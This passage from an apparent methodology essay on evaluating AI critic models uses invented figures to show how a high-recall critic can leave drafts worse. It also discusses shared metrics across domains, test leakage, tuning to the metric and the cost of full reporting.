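Suppose, using invented figures, that the purifier pipeline writes 200 new drafts with 20 claims each, and experts find 200 of the 4,000 claims faulty, a base rate of 5%. The developer tests the example critic (critic A) and a critic that flags claims more readily (critic B) on copies of the same drafts. In the matched baseline, the writing agent rechecks its own drafts on the same budget. The agent repairs 30 faulty claims and introduces faults into 10 sound ones, leaving 180 faulty claims.

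| Entry | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 3, prompt 12, tested in March 2026 | Model 5, prompt 2, tested in March 2026 |
| Tools and evidence | Web search; saved sources and full log | The same |
| Unit and positive class | One claim; faulty is positive | The same |
| Faulty claims: flagged, passed, no verdict | 168, 28, 4 | 186, 12, 2 |
| Sound claims: flagged, passed, no verdict | 380, 3,344, 76 | 1,140, 2,622, 38 |
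| **Recall, counting only flags with the right reason** | **160 of 200 (80%)** | **180 of 200 (90%)** |
| Recall on hallucinations | 82 of 90 (91%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |
| Recall on invalid correlations | 15 of 30 (50%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Recall on unjustified conclusions | 63 of 80 (79%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Recall on serious errors of any kind | 34 of 40 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
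| Precision at a 5% base rate | 31% | 14% |
| Localisation | 160 of 168 (95%) | 180 of 186 (97%) |
| Abstentions | 2%; the system lets the claims through | 1%; the system lets the claims through |
| Uptake | 126 of 168 (75%) | 140 of 186 (75%) |
| Faulty claims repaired | 100 | 111 |
| Sound claims spoiled | 38 | 114 |
| **Faulty claims in the final drafts** | **138** | **203** |
| Compared with the matched baseline | 42 fewer | 23 more |
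| Cost per draft | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost per error removed, compared with no checking | $1.61 | None removed overall |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 74% to 85% | 85% to 93% |
| Faulty claims left in five runs | 130 to 149 | 188 to 219 |

Critic B leaves 203 faulty claims, three more than the drafts contained before any checking, yet a developer who compared only recall would choose it. Compared with A, B repairs 11 more errors but spoils 76 more sound claims. B would be the better choice only if each extra repair prevented about seven times as much harm as each spoiled claim caused.

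The result also depends on the writing agent. In this example, the agent responds to 10% of false alarms by making a correct claim wrong. If that share fell below about 1.4% and the agent still fixed the same number of real errors, B would leave fewer errors than A. B could therefore suit a writing agent that checks each warning before acting on it.

Of B's 20 extra catches, 18 are invalid correlations or unjustified conclusions and only 2 are hallucinations, so another option is to keep A for facts and citations and use B only for claims based on inference. To judge whether that would help, the developer would need B's false alarm rate on sound claims of that type, which the minimum report doesn't include.

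### One form for very different domains

The proposed set of metrics has a shared core and a separate module for each domain, because a critic of legal citations and a critic of mathematical proofs look for very different faults. The core contains the counts, false alarms, abstentions and effects on the final result. Each module defines the kinds of error, the severity scale and the rules for labelling. The module for proofs might distinguish invalid steps from missing cases, and the one for research reports could use the three kinds of error in the purifier example.

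STARD follows a similar plan. Its developers chose one list for every type of medical test and invited other groups to write extensions for particular tests or diseases. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, the developers believed that authors and editors would accept a single list more easily than several. STARD is a precedent for this design, but it doesn't show that a single list works better.

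Two benchmarks show that the same scores can be used for different kinds of error, although both test how models respond to faulty user requests, not how critics judge another agent's work. *RPCBench* scores detection, explanation, handling of the problem and faithfulness to the evidence across five domains, including films, news and books. GPT-5.5 noticed 59.6% of the faulty requests and earned 92% of the available marks for explaining the faults it noticed. Detection was its weak point, but its combined score of 0.52 (out of 1) doesn't show this.

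*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates detection, identification, correction and guidance for 14 kinds of error, from spelling mistakes to logical fallacies. The 13 models tested, which are now old, had an average F1 of 47% for detection and 23% for accurate correction.

Both benchmarks would also benefit from a stricter common set of metrics. Zeng and colleagues balance their faulty prompts with correct ones from a different dataset, so a model might tell them apart by style. RPCBench includes a correct version of each faulty request, which would be a much better control, but its main results omit the false alarm rate.

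There is therefore some evidence that a shared core of metrics is practical. Even with one, 80% recall on errors in legal citations wouldn't be equivalent to 80% recall on errors in proofs, because one set of errors may be much harder to find.

### Published tests and training data

Once a test is public, its cases and answers can end up in a model's training data. A critic might then recognise a planted error instead of finding it. To reduce this risk, test designers usually publish a few examples, keep the rest private and replace some cases regularly.

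When new cases replace published ones, a critic's score may drop because the new cases are harder or because the published cases had leaked into its training data. Running an older critic on both sets can help separate these explanations. Suppose a new critic catches 90% of the errors in the published cases but only 76% in the new ones. An older critic, whose training ended before either set was published, catches 78% and 77%. The new cases are then only slightly harder for the older critic, so a leak could explain most of the new critic's 14-point drop.

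This reply is plausible, but the evidence on STARD isn't relevant to it, because blood tests, unlike AI critics, can't memorise the cases used to evaluate them. Outsiders also can't check the labels on private cases and must trust whoever holds them, so a second group of experts should audit a sample.

### Tuning a critic to the metric

Developers who know which number buyers will compare have a reason to improve that number at the expense of everything else. They can also get a better number by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true recall of 80% and tests each on 200 errors. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 85%.

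The remedy is to keep the audit set separate from the tuning set. The developer chooses the prompt and threshold on the tuning set, records both choices, and then runs the critic once on the audit set. In the example, the winning prompt's expected score on the new errors would fall back to 80%. Statistical reasoning alone supports this part of the reply, provided the developer runs the audit only once, because publishing only the best of ten audits would bring the problem back.

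A separate audit set doesn't help when the metric itself is a poor target. If buyers looked only at recall, developers could build critics like B, whose recall would stay high on new cases. Publishing false alarms and spoiled claims beside recall exposes that strategy. It also seems likely to discourage developers from using it, but that depends on whether buyers consider all three measures.

### The cost of full reporting

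Checking a completed form needn't take long. In their study of *European Radiology*, Stahl and colleagues needed a median of 19.5 minutes to score a paper on 29 items. The expert in the trial by Blanco and colleagues needed an average of 87 minutes to check eight items and write requests to the authors. Labeling claims is likely to take far longer. At three minutes per claim, an expert would need 200 hours to label the 4,000 claims in the worked example.

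A smaller tier could be enough for low-stakes uses, such as a critic whose flags a person always reviews and whose mistakes are easy to reverse. The developer would describe the critic and its evidence, state the unit and positive class, and report the raw counts, recall, false alarm rate and abstentions. By the earlier sample-size formula, the developer could estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points using 62 planted errors, and the false alarm rate to within about 5 using 138 clean controls. At three minutes per item, experts could confirm all 200 in ten hours, not counting the time needed to plant the errors.

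The arithmetic shows that this tier requires fewer resources. It's plausible, but not shown, that more developers would complete it properly. The medical trials don't show that a short list is enough by itself. Blanco and colleagues and Speich and colleagues both used short lists, but only the trial in which an expert checked the manuscripts found an improvement, so the smaller tier would need checking too.

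The smaller form would also support fewer conclusions. Precision on planted errors is weak evidence of precision in use. The test doesn't measure repairs or spoiled claims either, so the developer couldn't say that the critic improves the final result. Critic B would show higher recall and more false alarms than A, but the results wouldn't show that B's warnings left the drafts slightly worse.
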